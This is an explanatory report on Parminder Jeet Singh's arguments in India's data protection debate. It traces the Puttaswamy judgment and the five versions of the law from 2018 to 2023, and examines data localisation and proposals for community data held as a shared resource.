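# Parminder Jeet Singh on India's personal data protection legislation

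## Singh and the making of India's data protection law

Parminder Jeet Singh is a writer on internet and data policy who took part in the debate on India's personal data protection law while at IT for Change, a research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru. The law went through five versions between 2018 and 2023. Singh entered the debate at the first version, a draft that a government expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna delivered in July 2018. Singh later sat on a government committee, chaired by Kris Gopalakrishnan, on data that does not identify anyone.

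In a 2018 policy brief, Singh defended rules on where companies must keep data, though much of industry and many of the non-governmental groups that worked on privacy disliked such rules. An article based on the brief, IT for Change's *Bringing data under the rule of law*, describes meetings in Delhi where any mention of them that wasn't hostile drew "strong morally disapproving glances". The article also warns of the danger to privacy from state agencies and calls for a data protection authority with constitutional status. In this view, Indian law should be able to reach data about Indians, and strong institutions should restrain the state's use of that power.

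### The Puttaswamy judgment

The constitutional basis for the law is a Supreme Court decision of 24 August 2017, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd) v. Union of India*. A petition filed in 2012 argued that Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity system, violated the right to privacy, and the Court first had to decide whether the Constitution protects privacy. Nine judges held that it does. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, the Court located privacy within the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21 and held that it extends to personal data and facts.

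The right has limits. The state may intrude on privacy for a legitimate public purpose if it meets three conditions:

- **Legality.** A law must authorise the intrusion.
- **Necessity.** The purpose must require it.
- **Proportionality.** The extent of the intrusion must match the need.

A statute that lets the police obtain a taxi company's records of one suspect's trips on the night of a crime has a good chance of meeting all three conditions. A statute that gives them every passenger's trips for ten years would meet the first but could easily fail the third. The Court applied this test when it ruled on Aadhaar, and it struck down the requirement to link Aadhaar numbers to mobile phone SIM cards as disproportionate.

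These conditions also bind Parliament, so a data protection law can itself violate the right to privacy if its exemptions are too broad. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a brief by PRS Legislative Research, an independent group that analyses Indian legislation, suggests that the final version's exemptions for government agencies may do so.

The judgment also put pressure on the government to legislate. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Are we there yet?*, the Court referred to the Srikrishna committee's work and said that it expected a data protection regime to follow. Sources disagree about the number of judges and the order of events. IT for Change's *Submission to Joint Parliamentary Committee on Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* says that a five-judge bench directed the government to set up the committee, which it dates to October 2017. PRS Legislative Research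 says that there were nine judges and that the committee dates from July 2017, a month before the judgment. This report follows the PRS account because it fits with the Court's own reference to the committee.

### The vocabulary, on a taxi ride

When a passenger books a taxi through an app, the passenger is a *data principal* under the law, meaning a person whom the data is about. So is the driver, whose name and movements the app also records. The company behind the app is the *data fiduciary* because it decides why and how to process the data. If it hires a cloud firm to store the records, that firm is a *data processor*.

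The passenger's name, phone number and route are *personal data*, which Section 2 of the 2023 Act defines as any data about an individual who is identifiable by it or in relation to it. Deleting the name is therefore not always enough, since a trip that starts at the same front door every morning can identify the passenger. The same section counts the state as a "person", so a city transport department with its own booking app would be a data fiduciary, just as a company would. Government agencies must follow the law unless a provision exempts them.

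*Non-personal data* is everything else. Some of it was never about a person, such as a map of road works. Some of it began as personal data and went through *anonymisation*, the removal of whatever could identify someone. If the taxi company turns its trip records into average speeds for each road and hour, the result is useful non-personal data. IT for Change wrote in its submission that city authorities need data on traffic flows held by Google and Uber to manage traffic.

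The boundary between personal and non-personal data is not firm. Someone who knows a neighbour's weekly appointment at a clinic may be able to pick out the neighbour's trips from a file without names. IT for Change wanted the law to make intentional re-identification of this kind an offence. PRS Legislative Research's *Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* reports that the joint parliamentary committee examining the Bill thought a clear distinction between the two kinds of data was impossible, because companies collect and move data in bulk. The 2023 Act does not address the problem, and it defines neither non-personal data nor anonymisation.

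### Five versions in five years

India had tried to write a privacy law before the Srikrishna committee started afresh. A 2010 government paper identified the need for one, a committee under Justice A. P. Shah recommended one in 2012, and three drafts leaked between 2011 and 2014 before the effort stalled in an election year. That left a set of 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, 2000, which made companies liable for careless handling of personal information.

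| Version | Formal title | Date | Data covered | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018 | Presented to the ministry on 27 July 2018 | Personal data | Data Protection Authority |
| 2019 Bill | Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 | Introduced on 11 December 2019 | Personal data, with a government power to demand non-personal data | Data Protection Authority |
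| 2021 text | Proposed title: Data Protection Act, 2021 | Tabled on 16 December 2021 | Personal and non-personal data | Data Protection Authority |
| 2022 draft | Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022 | Released on 18 November 2022 | Digital personal data | Data Protection Board |
| 2023 Act | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Enacted on 11 August 2023 | Digital personal data | Data Protection Board |

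The 2018 draft gave data principals the right to see and correct their data, to move it to another company, and to stop its continued disclosure (the "right to be forgotten"). It created an authority with a chairperson and six members, which could write regulations, investigate and impose fines. It also required companies to keep a copy of personal data in India, a subject Singh wrote about that year.

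The 2019 Bill kept this framework and added a clause letting the central government direct companies to hand over non-personal data. Other new clauses covered social media platforms and a "sandbox" for testing new technology under the regulator's supervision. The joint parliamentary committee, chaired by P. P. Chaudhary, spent two years on the Bill and expanded it further. It wanted one statute and one regulator for all data, so it dropped the word "personal" from the title. It also wanted companies to report every breach of personal data within 72 hours, and the whole law to take effect within 24 months.

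In August 2022 the government withdrew the Bill, reportedly because the joint committee had proposed more than 80 changes. Future of Privacy Forum doubts that this was the only reason, since the government could have worked many of the changes into the text. It points to opposition from global companies and the United States government to the controls on cross-border data, a wider dispute between the Indian government and American technology firms, criticism of the exemptions for government agencies, and the Bill's overly broad scope. This argument is circumstantial, since it rests on which disputes were still open when the Bill was withdrawn. Future of Privacy Forum also leaves it unclear whether the government, in withdrawing the Bill, was conceding the criticism of the exemptions or avoiding it.

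The replacement was much narrower. PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022* records that the new draft dropped both the right to move data and the right to be forgotten. The draft also replaced the authority with a board whose composition and terms of appointment the government would decide later. Consent remained the usual basis for processing, but the draft deemed people to have consented in some cases, including state services, employment and medical emergencies. The 2023 Act kept the board but replaced deemed consent with a list of "certain legitimate uses" that need no consent. The legislation no longer covered non-personal data, the subject of the committee on which Singh sat.

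### What is in force in December 2026

The Act has been on the statute book for more than three years, and most of it does not yet bind anyone. It allows the government to start different provisions on different dates. India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), the official text, lists three batches:

- **13 November 2025:** the definitions, the sections that establish the Data Protection Board, the government's power to make rules, and some amendments to other laws.
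- **13 November 2026:** the duty of consent managers to register, and the Board's power to inquire into breaches of their registration conditions.
- **13 May 2027:** nearly everything else, including notice and consent, the rights of data principals, the duties of data fiduciaries and the penalties.

Section 16, on sending data abroad, and section 17, on exemptions, bear most directly on Singh's arguments. Both belong to the May 2027 batch, so neither is in operation yet. The official text puzzlingly places sections 36 and 37, which let the government call for information and issue directions, in both the first batch and the last.

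The detailed rules under the Act take effect in the same three steps. Even section 3, which determines what processing the Act applies to, starts only in May 2027, and until then the 2011 rules still apply to companies. Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) was therefore premature in announcing the "full operationalisation" of the Act when the government notified the rules in November 2025.

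The most recent part of the law to take effect covers consent managers, companies that let a person give, review and withdraw consent across many services from one place. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that Indian companies with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees (20 million) may now apply to the Board for registration. In 2020, IT for Change complained that the 2019 Bill did not properly define these intermediaries, and asked for a limit on what they could do with the data passing through them. The 2023 Act defines them and makes them accountable to the data principal.

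The Data Protection Board, which is to register consent managers, has no members. Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*, noted that the ministry opened the application portal on 14 November without naming any. The ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, but an official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were not final as of the day the portal opened (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government has begun to clarify the legislation. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an order on consent for children and people with disabilities, and on data audits.

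### Which texts are Singh's

IT for Change published a great deal on data in these years, but not all of it was Singh's work. The organisation's catalogue, *Internet Governance publications*, lists a July 2017 presentation on data as a raw material of the global economy under Singh's name alone. It lists a December 2017 paper on data flows in trade deals, a subject close to Singh's, under Anita Gurumurthy, Amrita Vasudevan and Nandini Chami. A November 2017 response to the telecom regulator on privacy and data ownership appears under the organisation's name.

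Singh's main text as sole author is the 2018 policy brief *Data Localisation: A matter of rule of law and economic development*. The catalogue lists only Singh as its author, although the summary in IT for Change's *Data Localisation* describes it as the organisation's brief.

The authorship and date of the article in The Hindu, *Bringing data under the rule of law*, are less certain because IT for Change's reprint has no byline or date. The organisation describes the article as broadly based on the 2018 brief, so Singh is probably the author. The article discusses the authority that the Srikrishna committee proposed, so it cannot be earlier than the committee's report of July 2018. It is good evidence of the position Singh took in the brief, but weaker evidence of Singh's exact words.

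Singh and Gurumurthy co-wrote a policy brief in January 2020, so its arguments belong to both. IT for Change's submission on the 2019 Bill followed in February, in the organisation's name and without naming Singh. (The organisation's summary dates the joint committee's call for comments to February 2019, ten months before the Bill reached Parliament; the year must be 2020.) The submission covers many more topics than Singh's own writing on data localisation. For example, IT for Change wanted companies to be able to charge people for exercising their data rights only when requests were unreasonably burdensome, and it wanted the regulator's code of practice to include a provision on employee surveillance.

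The non-personal data committee's reports came later in 2020. Singh was one of several members, so a recommendation by the committee does not establish that Singh argued for it or even agreed with it. Singh's remarks in the press are more personal, but journalists chose which ones to publish.

These dated texts are all from 2020 or earlier, before the 2021 text, the 2022 draft and the 2023 Act. The two that Singh certainly wrote alone are from 2017 and 2018. Singh's arguments can be compared with the Act to see where they agree, but they were about earlier proposals and do not show what Singh thought of the law that Parliament passed.

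## Keeping data in India

Laws that keep data in a country vary in strictness. Suppose a hospital chain in Delhi stores its patient records with a cloud company in Singapore. A law could leave the records there but require the chain to keep a copy on a server in India, which is called mirroring. A stricter law could require the chain to store the records only in India. Another could let the records leave India only on certain conditions, such as each patient's consent. Bailey and Parsheera (2019), in *Data localisation in India*, use "data localisation" only for mandatory local storage, whether of a copy or of the only version. Other writers use it for any restriction on sending data abroad. A law that requires local storage may still let a company process the data elsewhere.

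### The storage rules, version by version

The 2018 draft had the broadest storage rule of the five versions.

| Version | Provisions | What had to stay in India | What could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | Sections 40 and 41 | A copy of personal data, with some exceptions; "critical" data exclusively | Other personal data, on conditions |
| 2019 Bill | Clauses 33 and 34 | Stored "sensitive" data; "critical" data almost entirely | Sensitive data on conditions; ordinary personal data freely |
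| 2021 text | Clauses 33 and 34 | As in the 2019 Bill | As in the 2019 Bill, with a larger government role in approving transfers |
| 2022 draft | Clause 17 | Nothing | Personal data, to countries the government approved |
| 2023 Act | Section 16 | Nothing, unless another law requires it | Personal data, to any country the government has not restricted |

The heading of clause 33 in *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019) refers to a "prohibition" on processing sensitive and critical data abroad, but clause 34 sets conditions for transferring both. Sensitive data included health and financial records. Neither the 2018 draft nor the 2019 Bill specified which data was critical; both left that to the government. The main change from the 2018 draft, according to Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021), was that much more data could leave India freely.

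The joint parliamentary committee kept this structure in 2021, and Law.asia called its localisation proposals the most contentious part of its report. The 2022 draft replaced storage requirements with a list of approved countries. The 2023 Act instead lets data go anywhere except to countries on a restricted list. Under section 16(2), stricter transfer rules in other Indian laws still apply.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025 brought back a limited power to make companies keep data in India. Section 10 of the Act lets the government impose extra duties on "significant" data fiduciaries, which it selects for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. Under Rule 13, these companies must keep in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with the traffic data about its movement. Once the rule takes effect in May 2027, the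 government will not need to go back to Parliament to order the largest companies to keep such data only in India.

### The rule-of-law argument

Singh's 2018 brief defended localisation on two grounds, the rule of law and economic development. The article in The Hindu sets out the first more fully:

1. For the law to govern something, it must normally be able to reach it and act on it.
2. Data now records social, economic and political life and helps to organise it.
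3. Data can easily move to places that Indian law cannot reach.
4. Some data must therefore stay within the law's reach.

The article, as reprinted by IT for Change, argues that the authorities may need data to punish someone who has harmed another person, and that regulators need it to do their work. It also warns that foreign actors beyond the reach of Indian law could use Indians' data for surveillance or to manipulate an election. The article contrasts its position with J. P. Barlow's 1996 declaration of the independence of cyberspace, which treated the internet as beyond the authority of governments. It argues that this view was fine while the internet was taking shape, but not once major institutions came to depend on it.

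Critics mostly dispute the third step. Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, argued in Bloomberg Quint (2018) that if Indian law can compel a company to store data locally, it can also compel it to hand over data stored elsewhere. For example, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, could bar Google Pay from the country if Google refused it access to payment records, wherever they were stored. Prakash conceded that this threat has limits, since the government could hardly block every Google service over a few refused police requests.

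A company with no office or staff in India might ignore an order to hand over data, but it could just as easily ignore an order to store data there. Local storage helps officials most when a company has some presence in the country but resists requests for data. Bailey and Parsheera accept that companies are more likely to cooperate when officials can act against their servers or staff.

Even if the server is in India, the police may not get the data. If the data is encrypted, they still need someone to decrypt it. The United States' Stored Communications Act also stops American companies from giving the content of users' communications to a foreign government without a set legal procedure, and moving the server to India does not change that. The move does not keep American agencies out either, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them demand data that American companies hold abroad.

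The article does not directly answer the point about jurisdiction over companies. It does propose treaties that would let data move between consenting countries while staying subject to the law of its country of origin. This implies that Indian law can sometimes apply to data stored abroad. The argument shows that the law needs some power over data, but not that local storage is always the best way to get it.

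The 2023 Act relies mainly on jurisdiction over companies. Section 3 extends the Act to processing abroad that is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, and section 8 makes a data fiduciary responsible for the processors it hires. If the Delhi hospital chain keeps its records in Singapore, it is still responsible under Indian law for their security.

### Surveillance by the Indian state

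The article also argues that because privacy is a right, the state has the main responsibility for protecting people's data, and that it can mostly do so only when the data is within its reach. Critics reply that the same access makes it easier for the state to spy on people.

Prakash argued that local copies would help Indian agencies conduct surveillance while doing little to hinder foreign ones. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that one US National Security Agency programme collected 12.6 billion records about phone and internet use from India in one month. Bailey and Parsheera also thought surveillance by Indian agencies was the more immediate threat to citizens, though they noted that citizens may have some legal protection against Indian agencies and much less against foreign ones. They added that under the *Puttaswamy* test the state would have to show that no less intrusive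 measure could achieve the same end, which would be hard for a rule covering all personal data.

Singh's side of the debate answered this objection. The article calls for stronger courts to restrain state agencies, as well as a constitutional data protection authority. It argues that fears of surveillance must be balanced against the need for a state strong enough to protect people.

If the storage rule comes first, agencies gain easier access to data before anyone has the power to restrain them. In 2019, when India still had no data protection law, Bailey and Parsheera called privacy and security "far-fetched or, at best, premature" reasons for localisation.

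### The economic argument and its costs

Singh's economic case concerns who benefits from data. According to IT for Change's summary of the 2018 brief, localisation is often necessary for the "digital industrialisation" of developing countries, and local and national data can support domestic industry. The article gives some of the reasoning. It treats data, and the intelligence that companies derive from it, as the key economic resources of a digital society, so whoever controls them largely decides who shares in the gains. A government that wants companies to share some of that data first needs legal power over it.

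Some critics dispute the argument that data centres bring jobs. Bailey and Parsheera cite a billion-dollar Apple data centre in North Carolina that created only 50 full-time jobs and another 250 in support work such as security. They add that most of the equipment in such centres is imported. But Singh's article doesn't discuss jobs in data centres, so these figures do little to weaken its case.

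A more relevant objection is that local storage gives Indian firms no right to use the data. A foreign company can keep its records on a server in Mumbai without sharing them with anyone. Prakash also pointed out that the United States leads in artificial intelligence without localisation. The article also discusses data-sharing arrangements, so it does not claim that storage is enough. However, a government could make data sharing a condition of a company's licence without regulating where the data is stored, an alternative the article does not consider.

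Localisation also costs money. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that the internet lets companies store data wherever it is most efficient. Bailey and Parsheera cite a 2014 study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, which predicted that broad localisation would cut India's GDP by almost one percentage point, though they note that others dispute this. They also cite a 2015 study by Leviathan Security Group, which found that companies facing such laws would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing. India had only about 1.2 percent of the world's data centre infrastructure in 2015, so companies would have needed to build much more of it.

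The article replies that the rule of law always has some cost. It supports keeping compliance costs low, but describes the initial expense as the price of leaving a "largely lawless regime" and predicts that delay will make the change more expensive. This argument may justify some expense, but it doesn't show that a particular storage rule is worth its cost, and the article offers no estimate of its own.

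Smaller companies are less able to absorb the expense. Prakash predicted that many small web services would block Indian users rather than comply, as the Los Angeles Times had blocked European readers when the EU's new data protection law took effect. The article has a better answer to this concern, suggesting an exemption for organisations that handle less than a certain amount of data.

### Nine designs compared

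Burman and Sharma (2021), of the think tank Carnegie India, scored nine localisation designs against the government's stated aims. They first dropped two aims, preventing foreign surveillance and enforcing data protection law, because they concluded that localisation achieved neither. Determined foreign agencies could still reach data stored in India, and Indian regulators could enforce the law against companies registered in the country anyway. The remaining aims were economic growth and police access to data.

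For each aim, they gave every design a mark out of ten on four criteria and multiplied each mark by a weight. The weights add up to 100, so the highest possible total is 1,000. For police access, the weights are 50 for speed, 31 for the range of data available, 14 for the risk of foreign companies leaving, and 5 for the risk of other countries retaliating. For growth, they are 38 for the competitive advantage to Indian firms, 36 for demand for goods and services, and 18 and 8 for the same two risks.

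Under the existing system, Indian police use mutual legal assistance treaties, which route requests through the other country's government and courts. A request takes about ten months on average, so Burman and Sharma gave the system three out of ten for speed, which accounts for 150 of its 507 points.

| Design | Police access | Economic growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| No localisation, existing treaties | 507 | 310 |
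| No localisation, new access agreements | 900 | 418 |
| Copy of all personal data, existing treaties | 488 | 429 |
| Copy of all personal data, new access agreements | 881 | 428 |
| All personal data stored in India, processing allowed abroad | 641.5 | 442 |
| All personal data stored and processed only in India | 598.5 | 418 |
| Critical data stored and processed only in India | 563.5 | 371 |
| Critical data stored in India, processing allowed abroad | 568.5 | 369 |
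| Copy of critical data only | 583.5 | 321 |

Burman and Sharma concluded that India should seek agreements with other countries to improve police access to data. To support growth, they preferred local storage with processing allowed abroad. They thought the 2019 Bill was not well suited to either aim. Their broader finding that legal power over a company matters more than the location of its servers supports Prakash's objection.

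The scores support that conclusion less than they might seem to. The design with 900 points assumes agreements that provide quick access in every serious criminal case, and Burman and Sharma acknowledge that existing agreements are narrower. They write in their summary that restrictive localisation does not speed up access, yet they give six for speed to every design that keeps data in India and forbids or limits its storage elsewhere, twice the existing system's score. They attribute the improvement to data held by non-US companies.

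The marks for mirroring are also inconsistent. Copying only critical data gets six for speed, while copying all personal data under the existing treaties gets three, even though the broader copy would include the critical data. If the broader copy received the same marks for speed and range as the narrower one, its police-access score would rise from 488 to 653.5, the highest of any design without new agreements. The broader design is close to the main storage rule in the 2018 draft.

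The winning design leads by only 13 points on growth. Half a mark for competitive advantage is worth 19 points, so a slightly different judgement could change the ranking. The marks are two researchers' judgements. The researchers thank Google India for its input, and Google had a commercial interest in the outcome. The study's explanation of how legal access works is more useful than its rankings.

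### Which data should stay

Singh wants general information and knowledge to flow freely as the norm, with minimal conditions. He does not propose keeping all data in India, and he objects to debating whether localisation as such is good or bad. He argues that different kinds of data need different rules, using news, bank records and a foreign client's files as examples.

News counts as general information, so it should circulate freely. The 2023 Act mostly allows this, but for a different reason. A story about a minister contains personal data, which the Act covers unless the minister made it public or someone had a legal duty to publish it. Even when the Act covers the data, the story can go to any country that the government has not restricted. But section 16 restricts transfers by destination rather than by kind of data, and it has no exception for news.

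The case for keeping bank records in India is stronger. The article mentions banking data without prescribing a rule for it, but its reasons for localisation include regulation and criminal investigation, which often require financial records. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank gave payment companies six months to start storing their data only in India, although they may process it abroad. Section 16(2) allows such rules.

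Bailey and Parsheera criticised the Reserve Bank for acting without public consultation and without adequately explaining why it needed exclusive storage. The bank already licensed these companies and could have tightened their reporting duties instead. Burman and Sharma argue that the rule is enforceable mainly because payment companies need the bank's authorisation and must register in India to get it. So even in the case that best fits Singh's argument, enforcement depends largely on legal power over the company.

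The article calls for exceptions for the privately owned data that Indian software and outsourcing firms handle, so that a foreign client's data can leave India. Section 17(1)(d) of the Act now provides one. If a Bengaluru firm runs the payroll of a German company's staff in Germany, it can send the data abroad without regard to section 16, though it must still keep the data secure. The exemption covers only the data of people outside India, so it would not apply to any employees in India on the same payroll.

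This exception cannot stop other countries from keeping their own data at home. Rama Vedashree of the Data Security Council of India dissented from the Srikrishna committee's report partly for this reason, warning that India's main markets could impose similar barriers and disrupt its outsourcing industry. The information technology sector made up about 7.9 percent of India's GDP in 2017–18. The treaties proposed in the article might reduce the risk if those markets agreed to them, but the article does not discuss what India should do if those markets retaliated.

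## Community data and other non-personal data

Suppose a ride-hailing company stores its records of every trip in Bengaluru on a server in the city, as a localisation law might require. The traffic department wants to know when and where people commute, but not who they are, so that it can retime signals and plan bus lanes. The company would rather keep the records to itself. Singh and Anita Gurumurthy argued that residents have a collective claim to such data, which they called community data.

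### From group privacy to economic rights

The Srikrishna committee's 2018 report already contained a short passage on community data, which extended the idea of privacy from individuals to groups. According to a ministry memorandum reproduced in SCC Online's *Constitution of a Committee of Experts to deliberate on Data Governance Framework* (2019), the committee compared data drawn from many people to a common natural resource because it is hard to say who owns it. The committee added that people may not realise what their data can disclose when combined with everyone else's. It therefore recommended a law to protect the collective privacy of any identifiable community that had contributed to such data.

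The memorandum also raised the economic concern that control over data brings commercial advantage, and that governments may need privately held data to make policy and run services. On this basis, the ministry set up the non-personal data committee in September 2019, with Singh as one of its eight members.

In *Reclaiming the person in non-personal data*, a 2020 submission by the Internet Democracy Project, Kovacs and Jain objected to this change of emphasis. They argued that the Srikrishna report had used the idea to call for stronger protection of groups, while later policy documents used it to shift control of data from individuals to governments or community leaders.

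### Why companies keep data to themselves

In their national strategies for artificial intelligence, Britain, France and India all wanted domestic firms to have wider access to data, but mostly hoped that companies would share it voluntarily under the right conditions. In *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*, Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) thought this unlikely, because exclusive data is increasingly the largest platforms' main business advantage. Companies do share some data for public purposes, as Uber did through its Movement programme, but only when it suits them or they lose little by it, and they have much less reason to help a competitor.

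Singh and Gurumurthy rejected the argument, which companies may make, that anyone else is free to collect the same data. They argued that collection depends on already owning a dominant platform. A start-up cannot record a city's rides until many residents use its app, and it may need the data to build an app they want to use. Companies treat the data they collect as their property, and this practice becomes harder to change the longer businesses rely on it.

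Singh and Gurumurthy divided data into personal, public, private and community data. Public data comes from government agencies. Private data arises wholly or mostly inside an organisation, like a taxi company's maintenance schedule. Community data is aggregate non-personal data about people outside the organisation, their belongings or their surroundings. Anonymised records of how Bengaluru's residents travel would be community data, even though a company collected them.

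Singh and Gurumurthy wanted the law to treat community data as a "common pool resource", a term from Elinor Ostrom's work on how groups govern shared resources such as pastures and forests. The comparison is imperfect because grazing leaves less grass for other farmers' cattle, while a traffic department can study trip records without using them up. Singh and Gurumurthy argued that data can be limited too, because in a working digital system it is tied to physical equipment and control that rivals cannot share, and overuse or pollution can reduce its value. The non-personal data committee later disagreed, describing data as something many organisations can use without degrading it. That view weakens the comparison with pasture but strengthens the case for sharing, since the company that collected the data would lose only its exclusivity.

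Singh and Gurumurthy held that whoever controls the "digital intelligence" in a sector, meaning the insight that companies derive from data, can coordinate and eventually control everyone else in it. They added that a group has a strong moral claim to control detailed intelligence about itself. They also asserted that a single controller is "exponentially more intelligent" than several, though the brief gives no measurements to support this. They left open how much processing turns community data into a company's own. For example, a list of trips and a model that predicts tomorrow's demand both derive from residents' journeys, but the company has added far more to the model.

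### A framework law for community data

Their proposed National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act would set general principles and leave detailed rules for each sector until later. The European Union's 2000 water directive works in a similar way. A community would hold the primary rights to its data and exercise them through a trustee, which for a geographic community might be the nearest suitable unit of government. Companies would be custodians of the data. Existing practices would remain lawful until the relevant rules were in place.

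An independent National Data Trust would decide which of their data companies had to share for free, which they could charge for on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and which they could sell in a regulated market. Smaller businesses could get easier terms. Collectors might also get exclusive use of some data for a limited period, to preserve their incentive to gather it.

The proposal also gave the nation overall controlling rights over data generated in India. This is hard to reconcile with community ownership. If the national government wanted Bengaluru residents' travel data and their trustee refused to release it, the government would appear to have the stronger claim.

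### Clause 91 and de-anonymisation

Clause 91 of the 2019 Bill gave the central government a more direct power to order any company to provide non-personal data, including anonymised personal data, for better targeting of services or for evidence-based policy. The power did not depend on a community's rights, and the clause provided for no trustee.

In its February 2020 submission, IT for Change called these purposes too narrow for uses such as traffic management and wanted the law to recognise a wider range of public interests. It also hoped that the non-personal data committee's work would lead to a separate law that allowed compulsory sharing while balancing other claims to the data. BSA, a software industry group, wanted Parliament to delete the clause and leave the question to a slower, more consultative process such as the committee's. BSA's approach had the advantage of not giving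 the government a broad power before anyone had settled how to weigh the competing claims, but it would not have helped the traffic department in the meantime.

IT for Change wanted its proposed offence of intentional re-identification placed in clause 82 and "de-anonymisation" defined in clause 3. It also wanted clause 25, on reporting data breaches, to cover accidental re-identification, including when a third party controlled the data.

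An analyst who deliberately matched trip records to a politician's public diary would therefore commit an offence. If a contractor accidentally exposed passengers' identities, the duty to report breaches would apply.

### The committee's two drafts

The non-personal data committee published its first draft in July 2020. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, the draft would allow any organisation to request data for sovereign purposes such as national security, public interest purposes, or economic purposes such as fairer competition. Raw data would be free, but companies could charge a fair price for data to which they had added significant value. They would not have to share algorithms. If a company refused a request, a new Non-Personal Data Authority would weigh the benefits of sharing.

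IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons*, first published in The Hindu, welcomed the draft. The reprint has no byline, but Singh is probably the author because the argument closely follows the brief's. The article compares data to roads and electricity, which many businesses need and governments have often owned or regulated. If all companies had access to the same data, they would compete on the services they built with it.

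In the article's account, the duty to share covers only data from society or community sources, and data from privately owned sources remains private. The PRS summary describes a broader duty, under which companies would also have to share raw "private" data. Under the draft as PRS describes it, a company would have had to hand over raw trip records for free even if it argued that they were private because its app generated them.

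In December, after more than 1,500 responses, the committee produced a narrower draft, the *Report by the Committee of Experts on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework* (2020) of the information technology ministry (MeitY). Compulsory sharing would now apply only to "high-value datasets", which benefit the public and are maintained by a government body or non-profit as trustee. The committee made no recommendation on sharing between companies for business purposes, noting that it already happens. Yet Singh and Gurumurthy had identified domestic competition as the key purpose of national plans for data sharing. Start-ups could still apply to a trustee for a dataset, but they could no longer demand data directly from a larger rival. It is unclear whether Singh supported this change.

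The committee also advised Parliament to delete clause 91(2) and the related rule-making power, so that separate laws would govern personal and non-personal data. The personal data law would apply where the two kinds were inseparable, and would apply again to anonymised data as soon as someone re-identified the people in it.

The proposals would have treated the Bengaluru trip records as follows:

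| Proposal | Who represents the community | Who may demand the records | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Gurumurthy | A trustee, possibly a local public body | Left to later rules | Free, at a fair price or on a regulated market |
| Clause 91 | Nobody | The central government | For targeting services or making policy |
| July draft | A trustee | Any organisation with an accepted purpose | Raw records free |
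| December draft | A government or non-profit trustee | The trustee, which then handles requests from Indian-registered organisations | Selected fields; the company may recover processing costs but not collection costs |

The December draft uses traffic data as an example. A non-profit trustee, working with the city's transport directorate and police, asks all the major ride-hailing platforms for the start time, end time and location of rides. If a company refuses, the Authority decides.

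### Whose data is it?

The committee defined a community as any group with common interests and purposes whose members interact socially or economically, even if only online. Kovacs and Jain pointed out that Uber's users would qualify, although they include smaller groups with competing interests. Data analysis also creates groups whose members may not know they belong. Nigam, in *[Vidhispeaks] The long road ahead in making community data rights real*, raised the same difficulty with public transport data, where the community could be the whole city, the people who use the service or the residents of each locality.

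The boundary matters when these groups disagree. Commuters might want the city to use the trip records to divert traffic through side streets, and residents of those streets might object. Drivers might worry that the same records would help companies cut their pay. A trustee for "Bengaluru" would have to choose between them. This is a particular problem for Singh and Gurumurthy because the first of Ostrom's eight principles, as they list them, is that a shared resource needs a clearly defined group.

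Their framework law would leave the choice of trustee to later rules, which could differ by sector. The December draft required a prospective trustee to show interest from a minimum number of community organisations and to hold a public consultation. These steps might expose a disagreement, but neither gives the trustee a way to resolve it. The problem is less serious where a community already exists and can choose its own representatives. Kovacs and Jain cited the Maori Data Sovereignty Network as an example of how community control can help a marginalised group.

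### What the records reveal

Trip records can identify passengers even without names, and a few records may be enough. Kovacs and Jain cited a journalist and a data scientist who re-identified people from the anonymised browsing histories of three million Germans and claimed that ten web addresses were enough to identify someone.

The committee accepted the risk. Its July draft would have made companies ask for consent before anonymising someone's data. The December draft replaced this with notice and a chance to opt out, which protects only people who notice and use the option. The committee also recommended differential privacy, which adds random variation to results so that they reveal little about any one person, and proposed that data derived from personal data follow the same storage rules as the original. But it proposed to indemnify organisations for vulnerabilities they fixed quickly,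 provided they followed accepted standards. That might encourage them to report problems, but it would not help a passenger whose journeys were already public.

The simplest safeguard is to request less data. The December draft allowed trustees to request aggregate data and required each request to be specific to its purpose. Average speeds for each road and hour may be enough to retime traffic signals, but planning a new bus route may require more detail about where journeys begin and end, so the risk cannot always be avoided this way.

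Even perfectly anonymous data can harm a group. Writing in The Wire, Divij Joshi and Anouk Ruhaak gave the example of farm data, which can help farmers grow crops more efficiently but can also help suppliers judge how much farmers can pay. To address such harm, the committee proposed letting a community complain to the Authority through a non-profit. Kovacs and Jain wanted more, including the power to inspect automated decisions and penalise those responsible. IT for Change's proposed offence would not cover this kind of harm, because it can occur without anyone being re-identified.

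### Trade secrets and competition

Businesses feared that compulsory sharing would expose trade secrets. Mondaq noted that clause 91 could be read to cover them. The December draft excluded trade secrets and any insights that private companies had inferred from their data. The committee argued that courts have mostly declined to protect freely available raw data.

That argument does not settle the case of the ride-hailing company. Its record of a whole city's trips is not freely available, and the committee acknowledged that a secret compilation could qualify for protection. The company could try to use the exclusion to withhold the data in the committee's own example. It would have a real commercial reason, since a competitor could use the data to see where its business was strongest. Combining trips from every platform and removing the companies' names would address much of this concern,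 and under the draft, trustees were to ask all the major companies for data.

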